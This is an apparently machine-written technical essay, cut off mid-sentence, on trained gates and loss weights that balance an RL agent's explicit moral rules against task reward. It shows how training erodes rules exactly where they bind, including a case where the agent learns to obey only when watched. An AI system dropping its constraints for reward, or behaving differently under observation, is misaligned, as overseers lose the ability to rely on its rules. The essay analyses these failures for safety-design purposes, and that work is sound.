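# Learned gates that switch off moral rules when trained on task reward

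## What is a learned gate over moral rules, and when does a rule bind?

A learned gate over moral rules is a trained part of an AI system that sets how much the system's explicit moral rules count in each situation. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to get autonomous systems to behave ethically. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) recount in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that logic-based methods dominated the field for most of its history. Many researchers have recently turned to reinforcement learning instead, and a system with a gate combines logic-based methods with reinforcement learning.

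Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A policy maps states to actions (or to probabilities of actions), and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Task reward is the reward for doing the job, with no penalty for breaking rules. If the policy is a neural network, gradient training adjusts the network's internal numbers in small steps in the direction that raises expected reward.

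Suppose a company runs a delivery robot. Its learned module was trained on many trips to find the routes that earn the most points. The robot also has a rule module, which applies explicit moral rules by forbidding, penalising or choosing actions, and one of these rules forbids crossing a playground. For one address, the fastest route crosses a playground and takes 4 minutes, while the road around it takes 7. A delivery earns 20 points minus 1 point per minute, so crossing earns 16 points and the road earns 13. The gate is a trained function that takes the current state $s$ as input and returns a gate weight $g(s)$ between 0, where the robot ignores the rule module, and 1, where the rule module decides.

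Some existing agents combine rules with learning. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that acquires default rules, each tying a reason to an obligation. The agent also has two separately trained networks, one for the task and one for moral goals such as pulling people out of the water.

### Where the weight sits

A designer can use the gate weight to choose between two policies. With probability $g(s)$ the robot follows the rule module, and otherwise it follows the learned module:

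$$\pi(a \mid s) = g(s)\,\pi_{\text{rule}}(a \mid s) + (1-g(s))\,\pi_{\text{learned}}(a \mid s)$$

At a weight of 0.5, the robot takes the road on half its trips to that address and crosses the playground on the other half. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues built an all-or-nothing version for Pac-Man in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018). For each move, a trained selector picks either a policy that obeys constraints or one that maximises reward. The constraint policy is learned from demonstrations, so it resembles an explicit rule module but isn't one.

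The weight can also average two scores for each action. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the learned module's estimate of the total task reward that follows from action $a$, and $M(s,a)$ the rule module's score. The robot takes the action with the highest blend:

$$S(s,a) = g(s)\,M(s,a) + (1-g(s))\,Q(s,a)$$

If $M$ is −10 for a forbidden action and 0 for a permitted one, crossing scores $16(1-g) - 10g$ and taking the road scores $13(1-g)$. The robot therefore crosses whenever $g$ is below 3/13, or about 0.23, so it can break the rule even when the rule's weight is above 0. Where actions are quantities, such as a dose of insulin, a designer can average the actions instead of their scores, as Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*.

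Finally, the weight can multiply a penalty inside the reward on which the learned module trains:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - g(s)\,\lambda\,c(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $c(s,a)$ is 1 when the action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. With $\lambda = 10$, crossing earns $16 - 10g$ and the road earns 13, so the robot learns to cross if $g$ stays below 0.3. The rule now works only through training, and nothing checks an action when the robot takes it. The gate itself can be trained on either $r$ or $r'$.

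Changing the reward is the most common approach. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 works that modify the reward function and 8 that modify the policy. As Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct the reasoning, moral good is one more goal that a user can specify, so it can go into the reward with the others. For example, *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) adds a bonus or penalty based on how far the agent's policy departs from one estimated from human behaviour, and scales both by constants.

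### A fixed weight, and why designers want a variable one

The simplest weight is the same everywhere. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested one in 25 text adventure games whose source code they had annotated for morally salient events. Their agent already had an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each candidate action. A language model, fine-tuned on everyday moral judgements, then scored how immoral the action was, and the agent subtracted 10 from the value of any action whose score passed a threshold:

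$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{classifier calls } a \text{ immoral}]$$

This is a blend of action scores. With a rule score of −10, it ranks the actions as $g = 0.5$ in every state would. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the value 10 as large enough to effectively rule out forbidden actions, which holds as long as no forbidden action is worth over ten points more than the best permitted one. Training cannot reduce a fixed weight, but the weight can be too small to outweigh the gain from a forbidden action.

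The penalty cut the average immorality score, which adds up the severity of harmful acts in an episode, by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The 64% in the paper's prose does not match its tables. The share of the game that the agent completed hardly changed (3.68% before, 3.64% after). When the games' own annotations replaced the classifier, immorality fell to 0.13, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes, not the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 inside the reward was less effective, with immorality at 1.26 even when the annotations were used as labels. The two penalties differ in both place and size, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

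One reason to give up a constant that works is moral. Hendrycks and colleagues label an action immoral when it is bad *pro tanto*, meaning that it has a bad aspect which other considerations could outweigh, but a constant 10 doesn't take those considerations into account. Wu and Lin likewise expect ethical judgement to depend on the present situation, so that patterns written by hand go out of date. A designer could adjust the balance by hand. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018) describes a parameter that moves a system smoothly from following only its learned ethical constraints to following only its reward. But one setting for the whole system doesn't adapt to each situation, so a deserted playground at midnight is still treated the same as a full one at noon.

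Control engineers also vary the weight because the learned agent's ability changes with time and state. *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024) objects that fixed weights neglect this. Adaptive designs give the agent more weight as training goes on, or where its estimates are more certain. Tian and colleagues also show that, in the idealised case where the system stores a separate value for every state, their update of a state-dependent weight never lowers expected return. They have no such guarantee for a single weight shared by all states.

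These reasons conflict. If the hand-written part is there because the learned part is still clumsy, its weight should shrink with practice. But a moral rule should keep its weight, because crossing the playground a thousand times without delay doesn't give a robot permission to cross it. A designer who borrows the adaptive weight from control engineering to make moral rules flexible may get a mechanism built to phase them out.

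### When a rule binds

A binding state is a state in which the action that earns most task reward is one the rule forbids, so that obeying costs reward. Write $P(s)$ for the permitted actions, and let $Q$ now stand for the true expected total task reward. The cost of obeying is then

$$\Delta(s) = \max_{a} Q(s,a) - \max_{a \in P(s)} Q(s,a)$$

and the state binds when $\Delta(s) > 0$. At the fork before the playground $\Delta$ is 3 points. This is a fact about the task and the rule, and it holds even if the learned module has not yet discovered the short cut.

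A moral rule does not bind in a state where the agent can obey it without losing task reward, even if some of the best actions for the task break it. Wu and Lin place a robot in a room of 10 by 10 squares, with milk in the far corner and 16 babies on the floor. The robot should not cross the 11 babies who are quiet. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, each 18 steps long, and Wu and Lin suppose that some of them avoid the quiet babies. If so, the rule does not bind at the start, however many of the shortest routes break it, because the robot can obey it and arrive just as soon.

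A rule can also start to bind partway through a task. In the wood-gathering dilemma of *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026), the first 8 units of wood break no rule, but each further unit counts as a violation and loses the agent a fixed 10 points. The designers set this budget below what an unconstrained agent typically gathers so that the constraint would bind. In the Pac-Man game of Noothigattu and colleagues, the rule is not to eat ghosts. Pac-Man can break it only during the 40 frames after he swallows a capsule, when a ghost is edible and worth 200 points.

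In most states of most tasks, then, the rule and the learned module agree, and the gate weight has no effect. Say the robot is on an ordinary street and both modules favour going straight on. It goes straight on whether the weight is 0, 1 or anything between, so an observer could not infer the weight from its behaviour. If the gate chooses between two policies, both pick the same action, whatever the odds. If it averages two sets of scores, the action that tops both also tops the average. If it penalises forbidden actions and the best action is permitted, the penalty only lowers the scores of other actions.

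Binding states are rarer in some tasks than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues counted immoral actions along expert walkthroughs of their games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned reward were immoral, so more than four in five broke no rule. This figure is only a rough guide to how often a rule binds. It counts actions rather than states, and some of the immoral actions may have had a harmless alternative that earned as much reward, in which case the rule did not bind.

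The average gate weight can be very misleading when a rule binds at only a few decisions. If a robot makes 40 decisions on a trip and the rule binds only at the fork by the playground, a gate that returns 1 at the other 39 decisions and 0 at the fork has an average weight of 0.975, but the robot still crosses the playground on every trip.

Disagreement between the modules does not by itself show that a rule binds, either, because a rule module that chooses whole actions may just be less skilled. Noothigattu and colleagues put the highest possible score at 2,170 with eating ghosts allowed and 1,370 without, so the rule can lower the score by up to 800 points. Their constraint policy averaged 1,269, and the remaining gap of about 100 points reflects its skill. A gate might give less weight to such a module because it plays poorly. *Rule suppression* refers only to a fall in the gate weight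 towards 0 in states where the rule binds.

A gate trained on task reward changes the weight it gives a moral rule only in response to task reward. More weight on the rule reduces task reward in a binding state and makes no difference in a state where the modules agree. Training therefore suppresses the rule, pushing its weight towards 0 only in the states where the rule would have changed what the system does.

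*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves a related theorem about learners whose objective and inputs leave out what happens to the person affected. Changing the labels for what counts as harm does not change such a learner's training at all. The theorem does not fully apply to a gate, because the rule module's choices do affect the reward the gate trains on. But they affect it only by lowering it, here by the 3 points lost by going round by the road. With the same states, the same proposals from both modules and the same rewards, the gate would learn the same weights whether the rule protected children or a newly sown lawn.

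All this is a derivation, and no published experiment appears to have tested it directly by training a gate over a module of moral rules on task reward alone. The closest work is by Tian and colleagues, who train a state-dependent weight to maximise return. However, their gate blends a learned policy with a controller that enforces physical safety limits, and their reward penalises violations. In the task of regulating a patient's blood glucose, the reward drops to −100,000 when the level leaves the allowed range.

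## Why would task reward teach the gate to drop the rule?

The gate that chooses between two policies follows the rule module with probability $g(s)$ and the learned module otherwise. A short calculation shows that training on task reward lowers $g(s)$ in states where the learned module proposes a forbidden action that earns more than the permitted one.

Researchers have already built gates of this kind for video games. *BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) mixes a neural network that plays from the screen image with a module of written rules, such as climbing when the player stands on a ladder. Its blending weight $\beta$ is the neural network's share, so $g = 1-\beta$, and the gate and both modules are trained together on game reward. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. In both systems, a language model wrote the rules, which are all playing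 skills rather than moral limits. The two systems are evidence that such a gate can be trained, but they don't show what would happen to a moral rule.

### The gradient

A gate of this type first computes a raw score $h(s)$, which can be any real number, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$g = \text{sigmoid}(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}$$

A score of 0 gives a weight of 0.5, a score of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a score of 6.9 gives 0.999. We assume for now that every state has its own $h$ and that the two modules stay fixed while the gate trains.

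Let $J$ be the expected total task reward. The standard tool for finding how $J$ responds to a change in a policy is the policy gradient theorem. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, state it as

$$\nabla J = \sum_{s} \nu(s) \sum_{a} \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $\nu(s)$ is the visit frequency, the expected number of times the agent passes through state $s$ in an episode (later visits may count for less). $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total task reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows its current policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) informally describes $J$ as an average of the values of all states, weighted by how likely the agent is to visit them. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. The theorem is useful because the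 formula needs no second term for that effect.

Now put the mixed policy into the theorem. The slope of the sigmoid is $g(1-g)$, so raising $h$ in state $s$ shifts probability from the learned module's actions to the rule module's at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial h(s)} = g(1-g)\,\bigl[\pi_{\text{rule}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{learned}}(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

Multiplying by the value of each action and adding up gives

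$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h(s)} = \nu(s)\; g(1-g)\; \bigl[Q_{\text{rule}}(s) - Q_{\text{learned}}(s)\bigr]$$

where $Q_{\text{rule}}(s)$ is the task value of the rule module's action and $Q_{\text{learned}}(s)$ that of the learned module's.

The same result follows from a formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). The formula applies to a policy that scores each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, of which the sigmoid is the two-action case. The gradient for an action's score is the state's visit frequency times the action's probability times its advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. We can treat the gate as a policy with two actions, "let the rule module decide" and "let the learned module decide". The first has probability $g$ and advantage $(1-g)(Q_{\text{rule}}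 - Q_{\text{learned}})$, and multiplying these gives the expression just derived.

The first two factors are never negative, so only the value gap in the square brackets determines the direction of the update. At the fork before the playground, the rule module takes the road, which is worth 13 points, and the learned module crosses the playground, which is worth 16. The gap is −3, so each update there lowers $h$. On an ordinary street, both modules go straight on, so the gap is 0 and the weight doesn't change.

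The gap can also be positive. Suppose the playground is so muddy that crossing it takes 9 minutes and earns 11 points, but the learned module proposes crossing anyway because it has had little practice in the rain. The gap is then +2, and training strengthens the rule for a reason unrelated to children. The written rules in *BlendRL* are useful for the same reason. In the submarine game Seaquest, purely neural agents learned to shoot sharks for points and never refilled their oxygen, while the blended agents could fall back on rules for collecting divers and surfacing.

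Visit frequency and the sigmoid's slope affect only how fast the weight changes. A state that the agent visits twice as often changes the weight twice as fast. The slope $g(1-g)$ peaks at 0.25 when $g = 0.5$ and shrinks towards 0 as $g$ approaches 0 or 1, so a gate that almost always picks the same module responds very little to a small change in $h$.

The expression has no term for rule violations. The gradient depends on the rule only through the task value of the action that the rule module picks, and it is largest where choosing that action loses the most reward.

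### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the results are calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment. Each episode is a single decision. In 90% of episodes, the two modules agree. In the other 10%, the rule forbids an action that earns 10 points and permits one that earns 6. Each state has its own $h$, the gate weight starts at 0.9 in every state, and each update adds the exact gradient to $h$ with a step size of 1.

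In a binding state the gradient is $0.1 \times g(1-g) \times (6-10) = -0.4\,g(1-g)$, so the first update lowers $h$ by 0.036. The updates get larger as the gate weight nears 0.5, where each one lowers $h$ by 0.1, and then get smaller again. The gate weight in binding states is 0.5 after about 33 updates and 0.1 after about 66. By then the agent breaks the rule in nine out of ten binding episodes, up from one in ten at the start, and its average reward in those episodes has risen from 6.4 to 9.6.

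The weight in all the other states is still 0.9, so the average over all states has fallen only from 0.90 to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

The weight falls faster when obeying the rule gives up more reward and when the rule conflicts with reward more often. If the forbidden action earned 46 instead of 10, so that obeying gave up 40 points, the weight would fall below 0.1 in 7 updates. If the action still earned 10 but the rule bound in 1% of episodes instead of 10%, the same fall would take about 660 updates. Rarer conflicts keep the rule in force for longer, but training still lowers the weight.

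### Why a high starting weight only delays the fall

A designer who worries about this might start the gate at 0.999 instead of 0.9. The first update then lowers $h$ by 0.0004, about a ninetieth of the first step from 0.9. With the same payoffs as before, the delay grows roughly tenfold with each extra nine:

| Starting weight | Slope $g(1-g)$ | Updates until the weight in binding states is 0.5 |
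|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | about 33 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 270 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | about 2,530 |

This is called saturation. Garg and colleagues study policies that have put nearly all their probability on an inferior action. Judged by task reward, a gate at 0.999 is such a policy. The expected gradient there is close to zero, and so is the variance of the usual gradient estimator, so random noise in the rewards doesn't move the policy away either. The policy can stay there for a very long time. In a problem with one state, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that a badly chosen start kept training near an inferior action for about 8 million updates.

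But the gradient never reaches zero or changes sign. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a softmax policy with separate parameters for each state reaches the best policy in the limit, assuming exact gradients, a small enough step size and training that can start from any state. A gate over two fixed modules is such a policy with two actions, so the theorem applies. With enough training, the gate's weight on the rule approaches 0 in every state where following the learned module is strictly better for the task.

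The training needed may be longer than anyone will run. Agarwal and colleagues give no convergence rate for this case and conjecture that convergence is exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) supports this with a multi-step problem in which, during the early stage of training, the best action's score falls and remains the lowest in every state from the third onwards. So a very high starting weight might last through a particular training run, but that protection disappears if someone trains the system for longer or raises the step size.

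Saturation also slows the weight's recovery. After about 300 updates, the weight in binding states falls from 0.9 to 0.01. If the designers notice and change the reward so that the permitted action is worth 4 points more than the forbidden one, the weight needs about 270 updates just to climb back to 0.5. From 0.001, it would need about 2,530.

Shindo and colleagues foresaw that a gate might come to rely on one module alone. In *BlendRL* they add a bonus for the entropy of the blending weight, which is highest when the two modules have equal shares:

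$$H(g) = -g\log g - (1-g)\log(1-g)$$

*GRAIL* keeps the entropy bonus, and both systems multiply it by 0.01. If the bonus is added to the reward of the worked example with a coefficient $c$, the weight in binding states settles at $1/(1+e^{4/c})$, which is effectively zero at $c = 0.01$. Holding the weight at even 0.1 would take a coefficient of about 1.8. The games have different reward scales, so these figures do not carry over to them, but in general an entropy bonus can offset a small difference in value and cannot offset a large one. It also pulls every weight towards 0.5, so it would lower the rule's weight from 0.9 where the modules agree, and it could never hold the weight above 0.5 where the rule reduces reward.

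The bonus did not balance both kinds of gate equally. *BlendRL*'s gate is a set of readable rules with trained weights. When Shindo and colleagues replaced it with a neural network, the blending weights had lower entropy in both games tested. The agents also scored lower, averaging 91.6 against 186 in Kangaroo and 17.8 against 39.9 in Seaquest. Entropy measures only how uneven the blending weights are, so the result does not show which module received less weight.

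### Four conditions

Four conditions must hold for training to drop the rule in binding states and leave its weight alone in harmless ones:

1. Task reward reaches the gate, so that training can change its weights.
2. Violations carry no price in that reward, or too small a price to cancel the gain.
3. The gate's inputs distinguish binding states from other states. If they don't, the weight can still fall, but it falls in harmless states too.
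4. The agent sometimes tries the forbidden action, so that training can register what it pays.

**Task reward reaches the gate.** If the designers set the gate by hand, or train it on something other than task reward and then freeze it, the gradient from task reward can't change the gate's weight. In *GRAIL*, for example, the gate for the game Skiing is a fixed program that always gives control to the rules.

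Freezing the gate doesn't protect the rule if task reward can change the rule module. In *GRAIL*, the rules use concepts such as "left of", and the agent learns from reward what those concepts mean. Shindo and colleagues point out that nothing in reward training stops an agent from swapping "left" and "right", so they add a second training signal that ties each concept to a definition written by a language model. Suppose a delivery robot has a rule against driving near children and a gate weight frozen at 1, but task reward trains its concept of "near". Reward would favour a narrower concept wherever that opened a short cut, and the rule would lose its effect even though its weight was still 1.

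**The task reward does not penalize violations.** Suppose that each violation in the worked example carried a penalty of $p$ points. The reward gap between the permitted and the forbidden action would become $6 - (10 - p) = p - 4$. With a penalty of 5, the gap is positive, and training raises the weight of the rule. With a penalty of 3, the gap is −1, so the weight still falls to 0.1, but in about 266 updates instead of 66. The effect depends on the average penalty per violation, so a 10-point penalty that the company imposes on only 30% of violations has the same effect as a 3-point penalty on every violation.

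The price need not be a deliberate penalty. If parents complain and the company deducts points for complaints, the rule may pay for itself at playgrounds where parents are watching. At an unsupervised playground the gap stays negative. A gate that can tell the two apart would then learn to obey the rule only in front of witnesses. (A penalty whose own weight is trained is a different case.)

**The gate can recognise binding states.** If all states share a single $h$ instead of having one each, its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the separate states. In the worked example, the harmless states contribute nothing to this sum and the binding states contribute $-0.4\,g(1-g)$, as before. The shared weight therefore reaches 0.1 after the same 66 updates, but it now applies in every state, including in the 90% of episodes where the rule did not reduce reward.

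During training this makes no visible difference in the harmless states, because both modules choose the same action there. The difference appears when circumstances change, for example when a playground opens along a street where the modules used to agree and the learned module chooses to cut across it. A gate with separate weights still gives the rule a weight of 0.9 on that street and breaks it one time in ten, at least until training resumes, while a gate with a single weight breaks it nine times in ten from the first day.

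A coarse gate, with a single weight for all states, can also keep a rule in force. Suppose the rule module scores 1 point more than the learned module in half of all episodes, perhaps because it steers more carefully, but following the rule loses 4 points in a tenth of them. The weight's gradient is then $g(1-g)(0.5 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4) = 0.1\,g(1-g)$, which is positive, so the weight rises in every state, including those where the rule binds. A gate with sharper inputs can keep the rule module where it gains points and drop it in the tenth of episodes where it loses them, so better perception would make the agent less likely to follow the rule.

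In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared a single weight with weights that depend on the state, on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The weights scale an extra reward that serves as a hint, rather than choosing between policies, and are trained on the true reward of the task. When the hint was good in every state, or bad in every state, the single weight led to faster and better learning. When the hint was good with the pole leaning right and bad with it leaning left, the state-dependent weights did best. A moral rule that binds in a few states and is harmless elsewhere resembles this mixed case, in which task reward favours a gate that depends on the state.

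Real gates usually fall between these extremes. A neural gate computes $h$ for all states from the same parameters, so an update made in one state also changes the weight in states that look similar. Lowering the weight at one playground would probably lower it at others, and perhaps at a school yard where the rule had never reduced task reward.

**The agent sometimes tries the forbidden action.** The worked example used exact gradients, but in practice a training program estimates them from what the agent did. With a gate weight of 0.999 and a rule that binds in 10% of episodes, the agent takes the forbidden action about once in 10,000 episodes, so a batch of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no violation. If the weight is exactly 1, or if the gate always follows the module with the larger weight, the agent never discovers that the forbidden action earns more reward. More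 generally, Agarwal and colleagues point out that in tasks with sparse rewards, a policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of zero, however far it is from the best policy.

The learned module must also propose the forbidden action. If it trains alongside the gate, as in *BlendRL*, it faces a similar obstacle, because its gradient in each state is multiplied by $1-g$. When $g$ is 0.999, that gradient is a thousandth of what it would be if the learned module controlled the actions alone. The delivery robot doesn't have this obstacle, because its learned module trained on many trips and learned the short cut before anyone added the gate.

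A violation that takes several steps is harder still to discover. Suppose that crossing the playground requires three decisions, and that the rule module has a weight of 0.9 at each. If the module determines the second or third decision, the robot turns back and earns 12 points, less than the 13 it would earn on the road. Once the robot has entered, its chance of getting across is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so entering is worth $0.01 \times 16 + 0.99 \times 12 = 12.04$ points. The gap at the entrance is therefore +0.96 in favour of the rule, so training at first raises the rule's weight there, even though a complete crossing would earn 3 points more than the road.

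Inside the playground, however, the gap is already negative. At the last decision, going on earns 16 points and turning back 12, so the weight falls whenever the robot gets that far. Once the chance of finishing exceeds one in four, for instance when both later weights have dropped below 0.5, entering becomes the higher-reward choice and the weight at the entrance starts to fall too. This order is why the proof by Agarwal and colleagues requires that training can start in any state. The later weights would fall quickly if some episodes began in the middle of the playground, but when every episode begins at the depot, the robot rarely gets far enough to change them, and the rising weight at the entrance makes such visits even rarer. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether gradient ascent always reaches the best policy under those conditions.

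## Does it matter what the weight is trained to optimise?

So far, the penalty for a violation has been a fixed number of points, but a designer can also let training set it. The robot then loses $w$ points per violation, where $w$ is a single trained number that combines the gate weight and the penalty weight from the earlier formula. Whether $w$ rises or falls depends on the training objective.

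Suppose the short cut across the playground is available on 30% of the robot's trips, and the robot currently takes it every time. The measured violation $v$ is then 0.3 per trip. The company permits 0.05, perhaps because the robot's sensors sometimes mistake a footpath for a playground. A crossing still earns 3 points more than the road, so the robot stops crossing only once $w$ reaches 3. The weight starts at 1 and the step size is 1. These numbers are invented, and the results below are calculated from the formulas.

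### A weight that the learner tunes itself

The simplest design treats $w$ as one more parameter of the learner. Training then adjusts both the policy and $w$ to increase

$$R - w\,v$$

where $R$ is the average task reward per trip. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $-v$, so each update lowers $w$ by 0.3. The weight goes from 1 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the fourth update takes it to −0.2. The robot now earns a bonus of 0.2 points for every crossing, and each further update adds another 0.3 points to the bonus.

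A designer can rule out negative weights by writing $w = e^{\mu}$ and training $\mu$ instead of $w$. The weight still falls, but more slowly. *You Only Train Once* (Sakaridis, 2025) points out that the gradient for every such exponent is positive when the losses are positive, so each training step that reduces the loss lowers every weight. With $v$ at 0.3, $w$ would take about 30 updates to fall to 0.1 and about 330 to fall to 0.01.

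Computer-vision researchers ran into the same problem in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and training reduces a weighted sum of their losses. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained a network to label every pixel of an image, separate the objects in it and estimate their distance. They note that weights learned directly on a plain linear sum "quickly converge to zero". Shrinking the weights reduces the sum even if the network doesn't improve at any task.

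This weight falls for a different reason from the gate weight in the previous section, which fell because obeying the rule lost task reward. Here the derivative contains no task reward, so the weight would fall by 0.3 per update whether a crossing gained 40 points or lost points. It stays the same only if the robot never breaks the rule. The more often the robot breaks it, whether to gain reward or by accident, the faster the penalty disappears.

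### A blend of two scores

If two weights must add up to 1, they cannot both shrink. Let $w$ now be a share between 0 and 1, let $T$ be a score for the task and $M$ a moral score, and let training increase

$$(1-w)\,T + w\,M$$

The derivative with respect to $w$ is $M - T$, so the weight moves towards whichever score is larger. Suppose the robot averages 14 points per trip, and its moral score is the share of trips without a violation, 0.7. The difference is −13.3, and $w$ goes to 0. If the company instead records the number of trips without a violation per hundred, the moral score for the same behaviour is 70, the difference is +56, and $w$ goes to 1.

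If a sigmoid produces $w$, the gradient is $w(1-w)(M-T)$, the same form as the gate's gradient in the previous section. But that gate compared two task values in the same unit, so changing the unit affected only how fast the gate changed. A blend compares points with clean trips, so the choice of unit can reverse the result.

Training pushes $w$ towards 0 or 1 rather than a compromise, because the blend is linear in $w$ and is therefore highest at one end whenever the two scores differ. At $w = 0$ the robot ignores the rule. At $w = 1$ it ignores the job, and it can get a perfect moral score by never leaving the depot.

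Scale differences this large occur in practice. *TRACE* (2026), a method for learning from heart recordings, combines a loss between 0.02 and 0.05 with another between 4 and 8. Training reduces losses rather than increasing scores, so if the weight between the two were trained freely, it would shift towards the smaller loss.

Sakaridis trains blends of this kind, with an added term that favours equal weights and limits their growth. In a task of labelling street scenes, the main loss ended with a weight of about 0.04 and an auxiliary loss with 0.96. In a depth-estimation task with three losses, when the auxiliary losses started with low weights, one of them ended with a weight of nearly zero. On the street scenes' withheld test set, the network scored 45.29% with trained weights, against 44.52% with the best fixed weights. Discarding an auxiliary loss that doesn't help with the main task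 does little harm, but a moral rule is supposed to count even when it doesn't help with the task.

### Kendall's repair

Kendall and colleagues kept trained weights but added a term that makes a small weight costly. For each loss $L$, the network learns a number $\sigma$, and training reduces

$$\frac{L}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

The formula comes from statistics. If the network's errors follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$, it is the negative logarithm of the probability of the data, up to a constant. The weight on the loss is $1/(2\sigma^2)$. A very large $\sigma$ would make the first term vanish, but it would also make $\log\sigma$ large. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to $\sigma$ is zero:

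$$-\frac{L}{\sigma^3} + \frac{1}{\sigma} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = L, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{1}{2L}$$

The weight therefore stays above zero for any finite loss. The weight times the loss is always one half, so the designer's choice of unit for the loss cancels out.

But the weight is smallest for the rule that the agent breaks most. Suppose the robot's rule about giving way to pedestrians has a loss of 4 and its rule about keeping off lawns has a loss of 0.25. The pedestrian rule gets a weight of 0.125 and the lawn rule gets 2, 16 times as much.

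Later work confirms the formula. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, derive that the best weight for each loss is its inverse. *REFINE* (2026) proves the same result for two losses in a method that learns from trajectories. *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models* (2025) reaches it by requiring a positive weight that adapts during training without collapsing to zero or growing without limit.

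*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) shows how much the logarithm matters in an experiment with a network that predicts a robot's next state together with a spread $\sigma$. One training loss was the squared error of a random draw from the prediction. A wider spread only adds to that error, and the learned range of $\sigma$ moved steadily down. The same range moved up when the network was trained on the likelihood, the kind of objective from which Kendall and colleagues derive their formula. The experiment is only an analogy, because this $\sigma$ describes a prediction and doesn't weight a rule, but it shows that changing the objective can reverse the direction in which a trained number moves.

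Kendall and colleagues treat a large loss as a sign of noise, and a low weight makes sense for noise. If a faulty camera reported crossings at random, the robot should not change its routes in response. However, the formula assigns the same low weight to a rule that the robot breaks because doing so earns more task reward. *U-Fair* (2025) describes this effect in depression detection, where a higher $\sigma$ goes with a harder task and keeps the model from optimising that task.

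For the delivery robot, a violation of 0.3 gives a weight of $1/0.6 = 1.67$. The weight starts at 1, so it rises at first, but a crossing still gains 3 points and loses only 1.67. The robot keeps crossing whenever it can, so $v$ stays at 0.3 and the weight stays at 1.67.

Suppose the robot had begun by crossing on only 5% of its trips. The weight would have moved towards 10, and crossing would no longer have been worthwhile. The dividing line is crossing on one trip in six, where the weight is 3. A robot that starts above that rate keeps crossing, and one that starts below it gives up the short cut altogether. This assumes that the weight adjusts much faster than the policy, but Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that it can adjust slowly. When they trained on a set of indoor images from two different starting weights, the weights took about 100 passes through the data, a quarter of the whole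 run, to behave alike.

Other recent work describes further problems with the formula:

- **A loss of zero.** If the agent never breaks a rule, the formula has no lowest point, and the weight grows without limit. Lee and March (2026), in *PISCES*, tried Kendall's method on a detector of unusual solar wind, in which some of the penalties can be exactly zero. They found fixed weights more stable.
- **Limits on the weight.** *Residual SODAP* (2026), which applies the method to a network that learns tasks in sequence, keeps each weight between about 0.0025 and 20. The lower limit is there so that training can in effect switch a loss off. A moral rule with a weight of 0.0025 would be above zero too.
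- **A short cut through $\sigma$.** *UDF-GMA* (2025) trains a related model, in which the network predicts its own uncertainty, to assess body movements. Early in training, when losses are large, the network may raise its stated uncertainty instead of learning from the data. The remedy is a second penalty on high uncertainty.

The formula can also produce a weight that depends on the situation, as a gate does. *Categorical Flow Maps* (2026) uses a small network to output a weight of Kendall's type for each pair of time points in a process that generates data. A version for moral rules could take the robot's state as its input. At the fork by the playground, the robot breaks the rule every time, so the loss there is 1 and the weight would be 0.5, too low to deter a crossing. On streets where the robot never breaks the rule, the weight would keep growing. As in rule suppression, the weight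 would be high on average and low where the rule binds, but it would not reach zero.

### A Lagrange multiplier

A designer can instead begin with a limit: get as much task reward as possible, with no more than 0.05 violations per trip. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend starting from a limit whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. They illustrate it with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when the agent is below it. In terms of reward, the problem is

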